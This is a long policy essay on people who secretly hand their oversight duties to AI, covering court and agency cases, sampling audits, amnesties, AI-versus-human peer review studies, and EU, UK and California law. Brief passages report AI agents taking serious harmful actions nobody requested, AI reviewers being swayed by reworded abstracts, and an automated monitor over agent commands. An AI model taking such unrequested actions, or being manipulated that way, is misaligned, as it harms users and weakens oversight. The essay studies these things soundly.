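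Assistance can be hard to tell from delegation, as a Spanish case shows. A judge left queries to ChatGPT in a ruling. The official who brought the disciplinary case proposed a 15-day suspension and thought the AI had partly replaced the judge's own work, according to ZOL FM's *CGPJ multa a juez por usar ChatGPT en una sentencia*. The disciplinary committee considered the AI a support and rejected the suspension. The judge instead received a €1,000 fine, which OECD's *Spanish Judge Fined for Using ChatGPT to Draft Judicial Sentence* (2026) attributes to the judge's failure to protect case data and inform colleagues.

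### Repairing the work

It is debatable whether an organisation must redo a decision that would probably come out the same. The Supreme Court of India took the strict view in *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (July 2026). An insolvency tribunal had relied on six precedents. Three did not exist, and the tribunal attributed passages to the other three that were not in them. An appeal tribunal repeated the list without noticing the errors. The Supreme Court held that a ruling based on invented precedents is no decision at all, even if the precedents did not affect the result, and sent the case back for a new hearing.

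Deloitte took the opposite approach. It corrected the citations and said that its findings and recommendations still stood.

The Indian court's position is strongest if the purpose of the duty is legitimacy, because the parties were entitled to a genuine judgement whatever the result. It would be hard to apply to an official who has made 2,000 benefit decisions, because cancelling them all would harm many people whose claims were rightly approved. A reasonable compromise is to redo the decisions with the most serious consequences, any that an affected person asks to have redone, and a random sample of the rest.

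The organisation should also tell people what happened. The Victorian department informed the family and replaced the court report. Deloitte told the finance department that it had explained the cause of the errors to its client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. But in letters the client later released, it objected that nobody had told it AI had caused them. The web page for the client's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) lists further corrections in February 2026, four months after the corrected report was published.

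### Looking back over past decisions

Suppose that a colleague redoes a random 60 of an overseer's 2,000 decisions, without seeing the original answers, and finds none of them wrong. If 5% of all the decisions were wrong, the chance of such a clean sample would be

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%

The error rate is probably below about 5%. By the rule of three, if a random sample of n items contains no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

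If a colleague rechecks 60 of the overseer's 2,000 decisions and finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is still about 5%, or 100 wrong decisions. Lowering that limit to 1% takes a sample of 300 with no errors. If the colleague finds one error among the 60, the limit rises to almost 8%, or about 150 decisions, and the organisation should take a larger sample.

An overseer may have delegated the work to AI even if a sample of it contains no errors. Catching planted errors doesn't rule out delegation either. Sampling is also a poor way to find rare disasters, so the most serious cases need a full review.

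The review should cover a longer period than the overseer admits to. The Victorian worker admitted using ChatGPT regularly for about a month, but the team had known about it for at least three or four months. The department reviewed all 796 cases the worker's unit had handled in a year and found signs of ChatGPT in 100. Reviewers sometimes disagreed because they couldn't tell whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from the unit's generally poor practice. They could still do the more important job of finding closed cases that needed further action, whatever the cause. None of the other suspected uses had the same potential effect on the assessment of risk as the first.

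### Punishment or amnesty

Harsh penalties deter people only if they expect to be caught. In the earlier illustration, the penalty had to exceed 20 units of effort when the chance of discovery was one in ten. If the chance is one in 100, the penalty has to exceed 200, and even dismissal may not be that severe.

A harsher penalty also gives overseers more reason to hide their AI use. Suppose an overseer can cut the chance of discovery from 10% to 4% by using a private phone and rewording the answer, which takes 2 units of effort. With a penalty of 20 units, hiding reduces the expected penalty by 0.06 × 20 = 1.2 units, which is less than the effort it takes. With a penalty of 40, the reduction is 2.4 units, so hiding is worthwhile. The total expected loss from delegating rises from 0.10 × 20 = 2 units to 0.04 × 40 + 2 = 3.6. Doubling the penalty therefore stops overseers who gain between 2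 and 3.6 units from delegating each check. Those who gain more keep delegating but now hide it, so the organisation catches 4% of their delegated checks instead of 10%.

These numbers are invented, and a real overseer may not calculate so carefully. But severe penalties have other drawbacks. They do more harm to anyone wrongly accused, and they may discourage colleagues from speaking up. They can also have lasting effects. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, organisers keep the names of offenders and may share them with other conferences and journals.

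The main alternative is an amnesty, in which the organisation promises not to punish people who report their own delegation by a certain date. Its big advantage is that overseers can list the affected cases, which no detector can do reliably. But an amnesty may seem unfair to colleagues who did the slow work themselves, and if amnesties were repeated, people would learn to wait for the next one.

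There is little evidence that an amnesty would work. The Victorian department emailed nearly 900 employees who had visited ChatGPT's website, asking for examples of constructive and safe use, and only ten replied. The email asked about good uses and reminded staff of their responsibilities, so it wasn't an amnesty, but the response suggests that a polite request from head office is not enough to get staff to disclose their AI use. Far more people admitted breaking the rules in ICML's survey, but it was anonymous, so ICML couldn't use it to find the reviews that needed repair.

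US aviation regulators waive some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own violations, but not if the violation was deliberate. This is only a partial precedent for overseers who report their own AI use, because undisclosed delegation is usually deliberate.

An organisation could offer an amnesty to a random half of its teams first and see whether they report more cases than the others. Overseers could send lists of the cases they delegated to an outside intermediary, who would pass on the case numbers but not the overseers' names. The amnesty should protect overseers from punishment for past delegation, but the work should still be repaired, and any later lies about it could still be punished. The amnesty is more likely to succeed if the organisation has begun planting errors or sampling old decisions, because an overseer who expects never to be caught has little reason to confess.

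## How to decide which checks AI may do openly

An overseer caught delegating a check to AI may reply that the AI did it better than they would have, so perhaps only the secrecy was wrong and the organisation should give the check to the AI openly. This objection is right for some checks.

### AI reviews compared with paid experts

The best evidence for the objection comes from peer review. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) used human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on researchers' drafts before they go to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high. The paper's sample covered 134 human reviews of 124 manuscripts.

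Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript under two conditions, one with the human reviewers' guidelines and no tools, and the other with a specially written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, from a different company, then compared each pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. Three former journal editors also judged ten pairs each, without knowing that an AI had written one review in each pair.

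The AI review won all 132 pairs on which GPT-5.5 was consistent, and 26 of the editors' 30 judgements, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). A separate audit of the reviews' claims about the manuscripts found an error in the AI reviews in 5.5% of assessments and in the human reviews in 15.9%.

Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their advantage when King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, which suggests that the AI judge didn't just prefer AI prose. Thirty judgements are also enough to show that the editors usually preferred the AI reviews, since the true rate is probably between 70% and 95%.

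*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) lists other criticisms: an AI generated the criteria for comparing the reviews, almost all the papers were quantitative, and the editors may not have known the papers' fields. The editors also had not read the manuscripts, so they could judge whether a review seemed useful but not whether it was correct. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in a later check, GPT-5.5 had the manuscripts and still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs.

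Other studies are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a comparison on 119 BMJ Open articles, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-generated rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of papers from the Nature group of journals. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often significant. Carnegie Mellon University reports from the same research that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human on 48.6% of papers.

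A good AI probably now gives authors better advice than most reviewers do. But King and Worthington did not test whether it should also decide what gets published. *AI as a peer reviewer*, the cardiology study, notes that researchers have mostly compared reviews as pieces of writing and rarely examined whether the reviewer's conclusion agrees with the journal's final decision.

### What changes when the AI is open

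In the largest open trial, the organisers of AAAI-26, an AI conference, added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The AI gave no scores and replaced no human reviewers. It produced all the reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar each.

The organisers received 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and the senior people who supervise them. On average, respondents rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The biggest advantage was in finding technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. But respondents thought the AI was more likely to make technical errors and to dwell on minor issues. The most common complaint in the written comments was that it judged novelty and importance badly.

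Overall, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among reviewers and their supervisors, 46.6% said the AI had raised concerns that a person would have struggled to catch, while 49.4% said it had overlooked points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. The respondents chose to take part and knew which reviews came from the AI, so their general opinions of AI may have affected these answers.

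Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in published papers. When they asked the AI for a review with a single prompt, it caught 42.9% of them. The conference's full system, which examined each paper in stages, ran code, searched the literature and criticised its own draft, caught 63.9%. No human reviewers took the same test, so the results don't show that the AI is better than people.

However, it does show a drawback of secrecy. A reviewer who quietly pastes a paper into a chatbot is likely to get something closer to the single-prompt review, whereas a conference can build a better system and measure how well it works. *More Versus Better* (2026) found that AI-generated writing in real reviews at the journal *Organization Science* was lower in quality and covered a narrower range of topics than human writing, though the reviewers who used AI may have been the hurried ones. The gap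 between a casual prompt and a designed system may also shrink, since Claude did well in the Harvard study even with ordinary guidelines and no tools. But if a reviewer uses AI secretly, nobody else can find out which model or prompt produced the review.

Claude Code's automated check is another example of open delegation. It did far better than human testers on planted dangerous commands. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users may choose manual approval for different kinds of work, so the check may not account for the whole difference.

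If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a business runs on. Although its testers caught few dangerous commands, a person is more likely to read one important change carefully than to check each of a hundred prompts properly.

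### Mistakes that AI overseers make

An AI that checks another AI's work often sees a procedural trace, which is the other AI's own written account of the steps it took. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five models made 4,551 judgements about restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation either met all of a user's requirements or broke one. The study did not find that impressive traces made the overseers gullible.

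The models caught nearly every bad recommendation, however detailed the trace, but more detailed traces made them reject more good ones. When customer reviews did not say which restaurant they were about, the average rate of false rejections rose from 39% with no trace to 60% with a detailed one. Three open-weight models accounted for most of the increase, and the rate for one of them rose from 58% to 96%. The rates for two Claude models rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Naming the restaurant in each review reduced false rejections, though they still rose with more detailed traces in the three open-weight models.

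If an AI with a 60% false rejection rate checks 1,000 items, of which 50 are wrong, it will reject 570 sound items that somebody then has to look at. An organisation should therefore count an AI's false rejections, as it would a person's, and try removing the trace before the AI overseer sees the work. This experiment used only errors that were visible in the evidence, so it does not show whether a trace can hide subtler ones.

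People can manipulate an AI overseer even without hidden instructions. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that superficially rewording a paper's abstract raised AI reviewers' scores without any change to the science. An organisation should therefore test whether wording alone can change the AI's verdict.

Using several AI reviewers may not help much, because they tend to agree with each other. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports a correlation of 0.49 between different AI reviewers' scores, but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. On 8,015 ICLR papers with both kinds of review, average human scores ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for AI scores. Human scores may have done better partly because the people who made the decisions had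 seen them. Still, an AI that checks another AI may miss the same mistakes, so any trial should include mistakes that the system under review has actually made.

### When a person makes a good AI worse

Adding a person to an AI check sounds safer than using the AI alone, but it isn't always. The person may find errors that the AI missed, and may also dismiss objections that were right. If the person has the final say, the combined catch rate is

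a × (1 − w) + (1 − a) × r

Here a is the AI's catch rate, w is the share of its correct objections that the person wrongly dismisses, and r is the share of its misses that the person finds.

Suppose a person reviewing an AI's check dismisses 10% of its correct objections and finds 20% of the errors it misses. If the AI catches 60% of errors, the two together catch 62%. If the AI catches 90%, they catch only 83%, so the person now lowers the catch rate. One solution is to let the person add objections but not dismiss the AI's, which raises the catch rate to 92%. The person then can't dismiss the AI's false alarms either, so this works best where a false alarm leads only to something minor, such as a second look at a file.

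These numbers are invented, but an organisation can measure the real ones with seeded errors. If having a person in the check lowers the catch rate, the organisation needs a reason other than catching errors to keep them there.

### Keeping people able to check

Someone who stops doing a check may lose the ability to do it. *The oversight paradox*, from the World Economic Forum, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and may become worse at noticing what a contract has left out. It argues that people keep their judgement through practice, and that a better AI leaves them less to practise on. Some respondents to the AAAI survey had a similar fear about reviewing papers.

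The argument is plausible, but the article does not measure how quickly the skill fades, and the argument does not imply that people should keep doing every check by hand. The article itself draws a comparison with pilots, who must regularly fly without the autopilot. An organisation could likewise give each overseer a random 5% of cases to decide without AI. This would keep them in practice, and their catch rate on those cases would show whether they were getting worse. New staff would need more of these cases, since they have not yet developed the skill.

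Even when an AI does a check alone, someone at the organisation still needs to be able to do that check unaided. Otherwise the organisation can't audit the AI.

### What accuracy cannot settle

A trial can show which checker catches more errors and raises fewer false alarms. It can't settle four other questions:

- Who answers for the decision? Turner accepts that AI may be better at helping authors to improve their papers, but argues that an accountable person should decide what a journal publishes. An organisation that uses an AI alone still has to name somebody who answers for the system.
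- Have the people concerned agreed? ICML let authors choose whether their reviewers could use an LLM. That seems a good model, because many people object to AI reviews whatever their quality. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* cites a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official ones.
- May the AI see the material? King and Worthington took steps to keep the manuscripts out of the AI companies' training data, according to Erz.
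- Does someone have a right to a human decision? The law may give them one, or the organisation may have promised it. In either case, evidence that the AI is more accurate is a reason to change the rule, but not to break it.

Acting on these considerations will lose lives or money if the AI is much better than a person at the check, and at some point the loss becomes too great. A patient may reasonably prefer an accurate machine to an accountable doctor who misses the tumour, but they can only make that choice if somebody tells them who is doing the checking.

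### A decision procedure

Ozturk and Hartzel (2026), in *Beyond the Principle*, studied eight organisations and found three common ways of dividing work with AI, ranging from people verifying an AI's recommendations to people supervising an AI that does most of the work. They argue that no single form of oversight can suit every task. The questions below are an untested proposal for deciding which individual checks AI may do openly.

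1. Does a rule, a promise or a refusal by the people concerned exclude AI? If so, the check is for humans only.
2. Can the organisation keep the material confidential when an AI processes it? If not, humans only.
3. Does the AI improve the check in a trial that counts both missed errors and false rejections? If not, humans only for now.
4. Does someone have a right to a human decision, or could a mistake do serious harm before anybody reversed it? If so, use AI with a named human decision.
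5. Does the AI do at least as well alone as with a person, and can skilled people audit a random sample of its decisions? If so, use AI alone with audits. If not, use AI with a named human decision.

In a named human decision, one identified person reads the case, records a provisional view, and only then sees the AI's answer. That person needs enough time, the authority to disagree and the ability to explain the result. An organisation that can't ensure all three should not choose this option just because it sounds cautious, since the person will do little more than sign.

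Audits of an AI working alone should cover what it approved as well as what it rejected. The organisation should repeat the trial whenever the model changes.

| Question | Routine software command | Reviewing a paper | Denying a benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI excluded? | Usually not | Only if the venue or the authors refuse it | Depends on the law |
| Can the material stay confidential? | Yes, with an approved tool | Yes, with a secure tool | Yes, with a secure tool |
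| Does AI improve the check? | Yes, in Anthropic's experiment | Yes, for advice to authors | The agency has to test it |
| Is there a right to a human decision, or a risk of serious harm? | No | Yes, for the decision to publish | Yes |
| Can AI work alone under audit? | Yes | Only for advice on drafts | No |
| **Result** | **AI alone with audits** | **AI with a named human decision** | **AI with a named human decision, if the trial succeeds** |

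For software, the category has to depend on what the command does. Listing files or deleting a temporary copy is routine. Deleting a customer database isn't routine and should go to a named engineer, even if the agent asks for permission in the same way. An auditor could reread a random sample of the commands the AI allowed each week and plant a few dangerous ones in a test environment.

Commenting on drafts and deciding what to publish are separate tasks in peer review, and they need different treatment. A researcher who wants comments on a draft can get them from an AI alone, because they can ignore bad advice. King and Worthington studied this setting. For the decision to publish, Turner describes their proposal that a journal release an official AI prompt and that authors submit the resulting review with a letter about any disagreements. The editor would read both alongside a second AI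 review from a private prompt, call in human reviewers for hard cases, and decide. The private prompt should make manipulation harder, though it won't prevent it. Given the complaints at AAAI, journals should probably also keep human reviewers for papers whose main claim is novelty. If the authors have refused AI, the paper should go to humans only.

Denying a benefit can leave someone without rent money long before an appeal succeeds, and they may want to argue with the person who decided. A named official should therefore make every denial, even if an AI would make slightly fewer mistakes. If a trial supports it, the AI could still check each proposed denial and send doubtful ones to a second official, without being able to deny a claim itself. Approving a claim is less likely to hurt the claimant, so an AI might approve simple claims alone, with audits to catch fraud and overpayments that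 the claimant would later have to return.

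## How to write a disclosure rule or a ban

Once an organisation has decided that a person must do a check, it needs a rule about what AI help that person may use. Laws in the EU, the UK and California require human involvement in some decisions, but they mostly don't specify what AI help is allowed.

### What the law requires

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act cover human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess job applicants or benefit claims. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed both articles until 2 December 2027 for systems like these, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a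 change.

Article 14 mainly concerns the companies that build the systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page says they must design each system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The Commission's *Article 26* page says organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

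Suppose a benefits agency appoints a qualified official to oversee a risk-scoring system, and the official secretly asks a chatbot whether each score looks right. Neither article expressly forbids this. A lawyer could argue that the system isn't being "effectively overseen" if the official never forms a view, but Article 14 uses that phrase to describe how the builder must design the system. The official has no personal duty under either article. The agency would be at greater legal risk if it had given the official too little time, because it might then have failed to provide the necessary support.

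Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a street camera. Before an organisation acts on a match, at least two people must have "separately verified and confirmed" it. If both gave the images to the same AI and copied its answer, that would hardly count as separate verification. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities, who are among the most likely users.

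Under *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people already have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes EU guidelines under which an organisation can't avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". If somebody routinely applies a machine's output without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

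By that standard, an official who relays a chatbot's verdict on a benefit claim has probably made an automated decision, unless the official weighed the verdict against the file. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly in the 2023 SCHUFA case, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies on the score decisively. But that case concerned a score that one company supplied to another, and neither Article 22 nor the quoted guidelines cover an employee who hides the use of AI from an employer. The duty falls on the organisation that controls the data, so it is unclear whether that organisation would be liable for a delegation it didn't know about.

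Regulators have also not settled what counts as meaningful involvement. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch data protection authority, acknowledges that the term has no full definition. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), describes it as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. An official who relays an excellent AI's answers might improve decisions without being actively involved. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, also asks whether the person has enough time. Its example is someone who must oversee decisions on 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long, which would mean reading 21 pages a minute.

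The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced in October that member states had agreed their position on a GDPR reform, which they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early compromise draft dropped a proposal to weaken Article 22. The existing wording applies until the negotiators agree on a new one.

The UK has replaced Article 22 of the GDPR with its own version. Under the new text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The article doesn't define "meaningful", though ministers can do so by regulation. Under the UK data regulator's *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, which predates this wording, reviewers should weigh up and interpret a recommendation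 and consider other factors, and someone who only relays an AI's output does neither.

UK law now allows organisations to automate most significant decisions if they tell people about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. An agency that wrongly believes its officials are deciding will not have told people that the decisions are automated. Hidden delegation could therefore put the agency in breach of the law even where open automation would have been lawful. Someone who asks for human intervention could also get a second answer from a machine without knowing it.

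California's privacy regulations have the most precise definition of human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the technology's output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Someone who pastes the output into a chatbot and copies the reply has not analysed it, so they would not count as involved. But the definition does not rule out using a second AI to help with the analysis, so someone who consults one might satisfy it. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

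| Law | What it asks of the person | Does relaying a private AI's answer break it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (not yet in application) | Competence, training and authority | Not addressed |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Real influence on the decision, according to EU guidelines | Probably, unless an exception applies |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22C | Meaningful involvement | Probably, if the organisation has not provided the safeguards for automated decisions |
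| California privacy regulations | Analysis of the output and other relevant information | Probably, if the business has not met its duties for automated decisions |

These answers are interpretations, since none of the four texts mentions an overseer's private AI. Data protection law often provides a simpler objection, because putting a claimant's file into a personal chatbot account can break it whether or not the chatbot influences the decision, as the Victorian child protection case showed. Peer review, code review and the rating of AI answers mostly fall outside these laws, so organisations that run them have to rely on their own rules.

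### Rules already in use

Funders, conferences and legislators have set different rules on AI use. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, banned generative AI from its grant reviews in June 2023. PREreview, a website where people review papers before a journal publishes them, expanded its policy in October 2026. Since January 2026, a California law, Senate Bill 524, has covered police reports written with AI.

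| Rule | What AI may do | What the person must declare or keep |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | Nothing in analysing an application or writing the critique | A signed confidentiality agreement that includes the ban |
| ICML, no-AI policy | Nothing that uses an LLM | Agreement to the policy |
| ICML, limited-AI policy | Explain the paper, find related work, polish text | Agreement to the policy |
| ICLR | Assist the reviewer, if the paper stays confidential | Any LLM use |
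| PREreview | Suggest ideas and structure | Any use beyond light editing |
| California police reports | Draft the report | A notice on the report, the officer's signature and the first draft |

The NIH based its ban on AI in peer review on confidentiality, because reviewers cannot know where an AI tool sends or stores an application. It treats even correcting a critique's grammar with AI as a breach. That makes the rule easy to understand, and nobody has to decide where polishing ends and delegation begins. But a secure tool would remove the stated reason for the ban. *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review* (Hoch, 2025) lists further reasons for restricting AI, including less rigorous assessment and reviewers presenting AI output as their own. A rule should state whichever of these reasons apply, so that a secure tool doesn't appear to make delegation acceptable.

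ICML offered two policies because its reviewers were divided. Of 500 past reviewers surveyed, 74 replied. About 40% of them strongly preferred a complete ban, and about 30% strongly preferred limited use. About half wanted LLMs banned from the review of their own papers. Agarwal and colleagues also found that around 40% of respondents would be hampered without an LLM's help in writing and might stop reviewing. The sample was small and the response rate low, but a total ban could clearly have driven away some honest reviewers.

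The ICML 2026 organisers knew that allowing LLMs to polish reviews would prevent them from using some detection tools. They also admitted that they could not realistically check whether reviewers used tools that protected the papers' privacy. To get enough reviewers to accept the ban, they required any reviewer who wanted their own paper reviewed without AI to be willing to review others' papers without it. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, also warned that reviewers who failed in their duties might have all their own papers rejected. Few employers can similarly make overseers live under the standard they demand from others, but an organisation could apply its AI rule to managers too.

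ICLR required reviewers to disclose LLM use and held them responsible for whatever the LLM produced. Authors learn more under this rule than under a ban that reviewers secretly break, provided that reviewers disclose honestly. However, a disclosure rule alone does not require a person to judge the paper. If a reviewer disclosed that an LLM had found all the paper's weaknesses, the authors would know about the delegation but still lack a human assessment. A disclosure rule therefore suits checks that AI may do, or help a person do, better than checks that only a person may do.

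PREreview tries to protect people who write in a second language by not requiring reviewers to declare that they used AI for occasional grammar checks or to polish a few sentences. Reviewers must declare using AI for ideas or for the structure of a review. The site will then label the review "AI-supported", release it into the public domain and leave it off the reviewer's ORCID record, an online list of a researcher's work (Sansing, 2026, *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*).

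PREreview's policy is unclear in two places. It tells reviewers never to give an AI a whole paper and ask for a review, yet it lists asking an AI to review a paper among the uses they must declare. It also requires reviewers who translate all their reviews with AI to declare it, so a person with their own opinions but weak English could get the same label as someone who had no opinions. Withholding credit is consistent with PREreview's view that it cannot accurately credit a person for AI's work. But a reviewer who declares AI use loses credit they would have kept by hiding it, unless PREreview found out.

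California's law depends less on what people choose to admit. If an officer uses AI to write a report, the report must name the program and disclose that AI wrote all or part of the text. The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. For as long as the police force keeps the report, it must also keep the first AI draft and a record of who used the AI and which recordings the AI drew on. EFF had criticised Draft One for not keeping such records.

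Keeping the AI's draft lets a defence lawyer see what the officer changed. If the officer changed nothing, the draft doesn't show whether they checked it against the recording. The police force will also have no draft to keep if the officer secretly uses a personal chatbot and types the result into the system. A rule that requires keeping drafts works best where the organisation supplies the AI tool and the tool saves drafts automatically.

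### Whether rules change behaviour

The American Association for Cancer Research banned its journals' reviewers from using generative AI in late 2023. It later ran Pangram's detector on almost 30,000 reviews submitted between 2021 and 2024. Nature's *AI tool detects LLM-generated text in research papers and peer reviews* (2025) reports that detected AI text fell by half after the ban, then more than doubled by early 2024 and kept rising. Across all of 2024, the detector found AI text in about 5% of reviews.

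The share of reviews containing AI text halved after the ban and then doubled, returning to its earlier level, so the ban's visible effect lasted only a few months. But the study had no comparison group. AI use was growing quickly everywhere, and it might have grown faster at these journals without the ban. The initial fall might also have been partly chance, since few reviews contained AI text in 2023.

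*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-Assisted Academic Writing* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 journals and more than 5 million papers, and found no significant difference in the growth of AI-assisted writing between journals with an AI policy and journals without one. This suggests that putting a policy on a website has little effect on how much AI people use. The study concerned authors, whom most policies allow to use AI if they disclose it, so the result doesn't show that authors ignored a ban.

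The randomised experiment at ICML is better evidence that a ban can partly work, because Pangram's software classed more reviews as human-written under the ban than under the rule that allowed limited use. Unlike most authors who submit to a journal, ICML's reviewers had each received a specific rule and agreed to it, but hundreds of them still pasted in LLM output. Crowd workers who were directly asked not to use AI also used it less, though mainly when the page made copying difficult.

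Disclosure rules seem to have even less effect. He and Bu looked for statements about AI in 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found them in only 76 (about 0.1%). At the cancer association's journals, which required disclosure, fewer than a quarter of the authors who appeared to have used AI disclosed it. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* describes a manual check of 100 articles flagged by a detector, five of which disclosed AI use.

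Some of these missing disclosures may be legitimate, because many policies exempt copyediting and a detector can mistake heavy editing for AI writing. But the gaps are probably too wide for this to explain every case. Authors also have less to hide than overseers, since authors are usually allowed to use AI, while an overseer who discloses that an AI made the judgement admits to not having done the job. An organisation should therefore expect fewer voluntary disclosures from overseers than journals get from authors, and should never use the number of disclosures to estimate how common delegation is.

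### The penalty for admitting it

People who hide their AI use are right to expect that others would think less of them if they disclosed it. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants consistently placed less trust in people and organisations that disclosed using AI than in those that did not. In one case, students' trust in a professor fell by about 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, a task close to an oversight duty.

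Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a sense that using AI is not a legitimate way to do the work. Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it compulsory removed the effect. Trust also fell, though by less, among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate.

*Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. Compared with participants who imagined using another kind of software at work, those who imagined using AI expected colleagues to see them as lazier and less competent, and were less willing to tell managers about it. Other participants did judge employees who used AI more harshly than those who got help from other sources. In a hiring exercise, managers who rarely used AI preferred candidates who didn't use it, but managers who often used it did not share this preference. The penalty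 was also smaller when AI was clearly useful for the task.

The participants were mostly judging strangers in invented situations, so a manager who has known an overseer for years may react differently. But both sets of experiments had similar results, which help to explain why voluntary disclosure works badly.

Schilke and Reimann did find one reason for honesty, which is that trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use. But exposure is uncertain, while the cost of disclosing is not. A person who cares only about their reputation will disclose if

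cost of disclosing < chance of exposure × cost of exposure

If exposure harms a person twice as much as disclosure does, disclosing is in their self-interest only when the chance of exposure is above 50%. If the chance is 10%, exposure has to be more than ten times as harmful as disclosure. Many people are honest for better reasons than self-interest, but a rule that relies on disclosure should not greatly harm those who disclose.

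An organisation can make disclosure less risky for overseers by listing the permitted uses of AI, which may make those uses look more legitimate, although no study has tested this with overseers. It can also ask every overseer the same question about every case, so that answering does not single anyone out, and keep the answers from whoever decides pay and promotions. These measures won't stop a client from trusting a check less after learning that an AI made the judgement, and the client may be right to.

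### Signatures and oaths

Many organisations ask overseers to sign a statement that they did the work themselves. For years, a simple tip for making people honest was to put the signature at the top of the form. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) reported in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* that people who signed before filling in a form cheated less than people who signed at the end. One of their three studies used mileage reports from a car insurer's customers.

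In 2020 the original researchers and others reported several failed attempts to reproduce the finding, including one with more than 1,200 people, in *Signing at the Beginning versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty*. A year later, the researchers behind the blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance data in the 2012 paper, and the journal retracted the paper in September 2021. There is therefore no good reason to move a signature to the top of a form in the hope of making people honest.

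Whether a promise makes people more honest can depend on its content. Zickfeld and colleagues tested 21 honesty oaths in *Effectiveness of Ex Ante Honesty Oaths in Reducing Dishonesty Depends on Content*. In the study, 21,506 people in the UK and the US played a game in which they could keep more money by under-reporting their taxable income. Ten of the oaths significantly improved compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved tax evasion. The other 11 had no significant effect. Neither experts nor members of the public correctly predicted which oaths would be most effective.

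An oath may help less in oversight than it did in the game. The players took it once, just before a short game, but an overseer might sign the same sentence 60 times a day. The officers in the US Army study had grown numb to what their signatures meant. An organisation that wants an oath should show it rarely and test more than one wording. It could assign the wordings to overseers at random and compare how many planted errors each group catches. The catch rate might rise because an oath pushes overseers to use a capable AI, so the test needs to include some errors that AI misses.

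Even if signing a statement makes nobody more honest, it removes the excuse that the overseer did not know the rule. That excuse complicated the cases of the child protection worker in Victoria and the US judge whose ban on AI was only spoken.

### A sample clause

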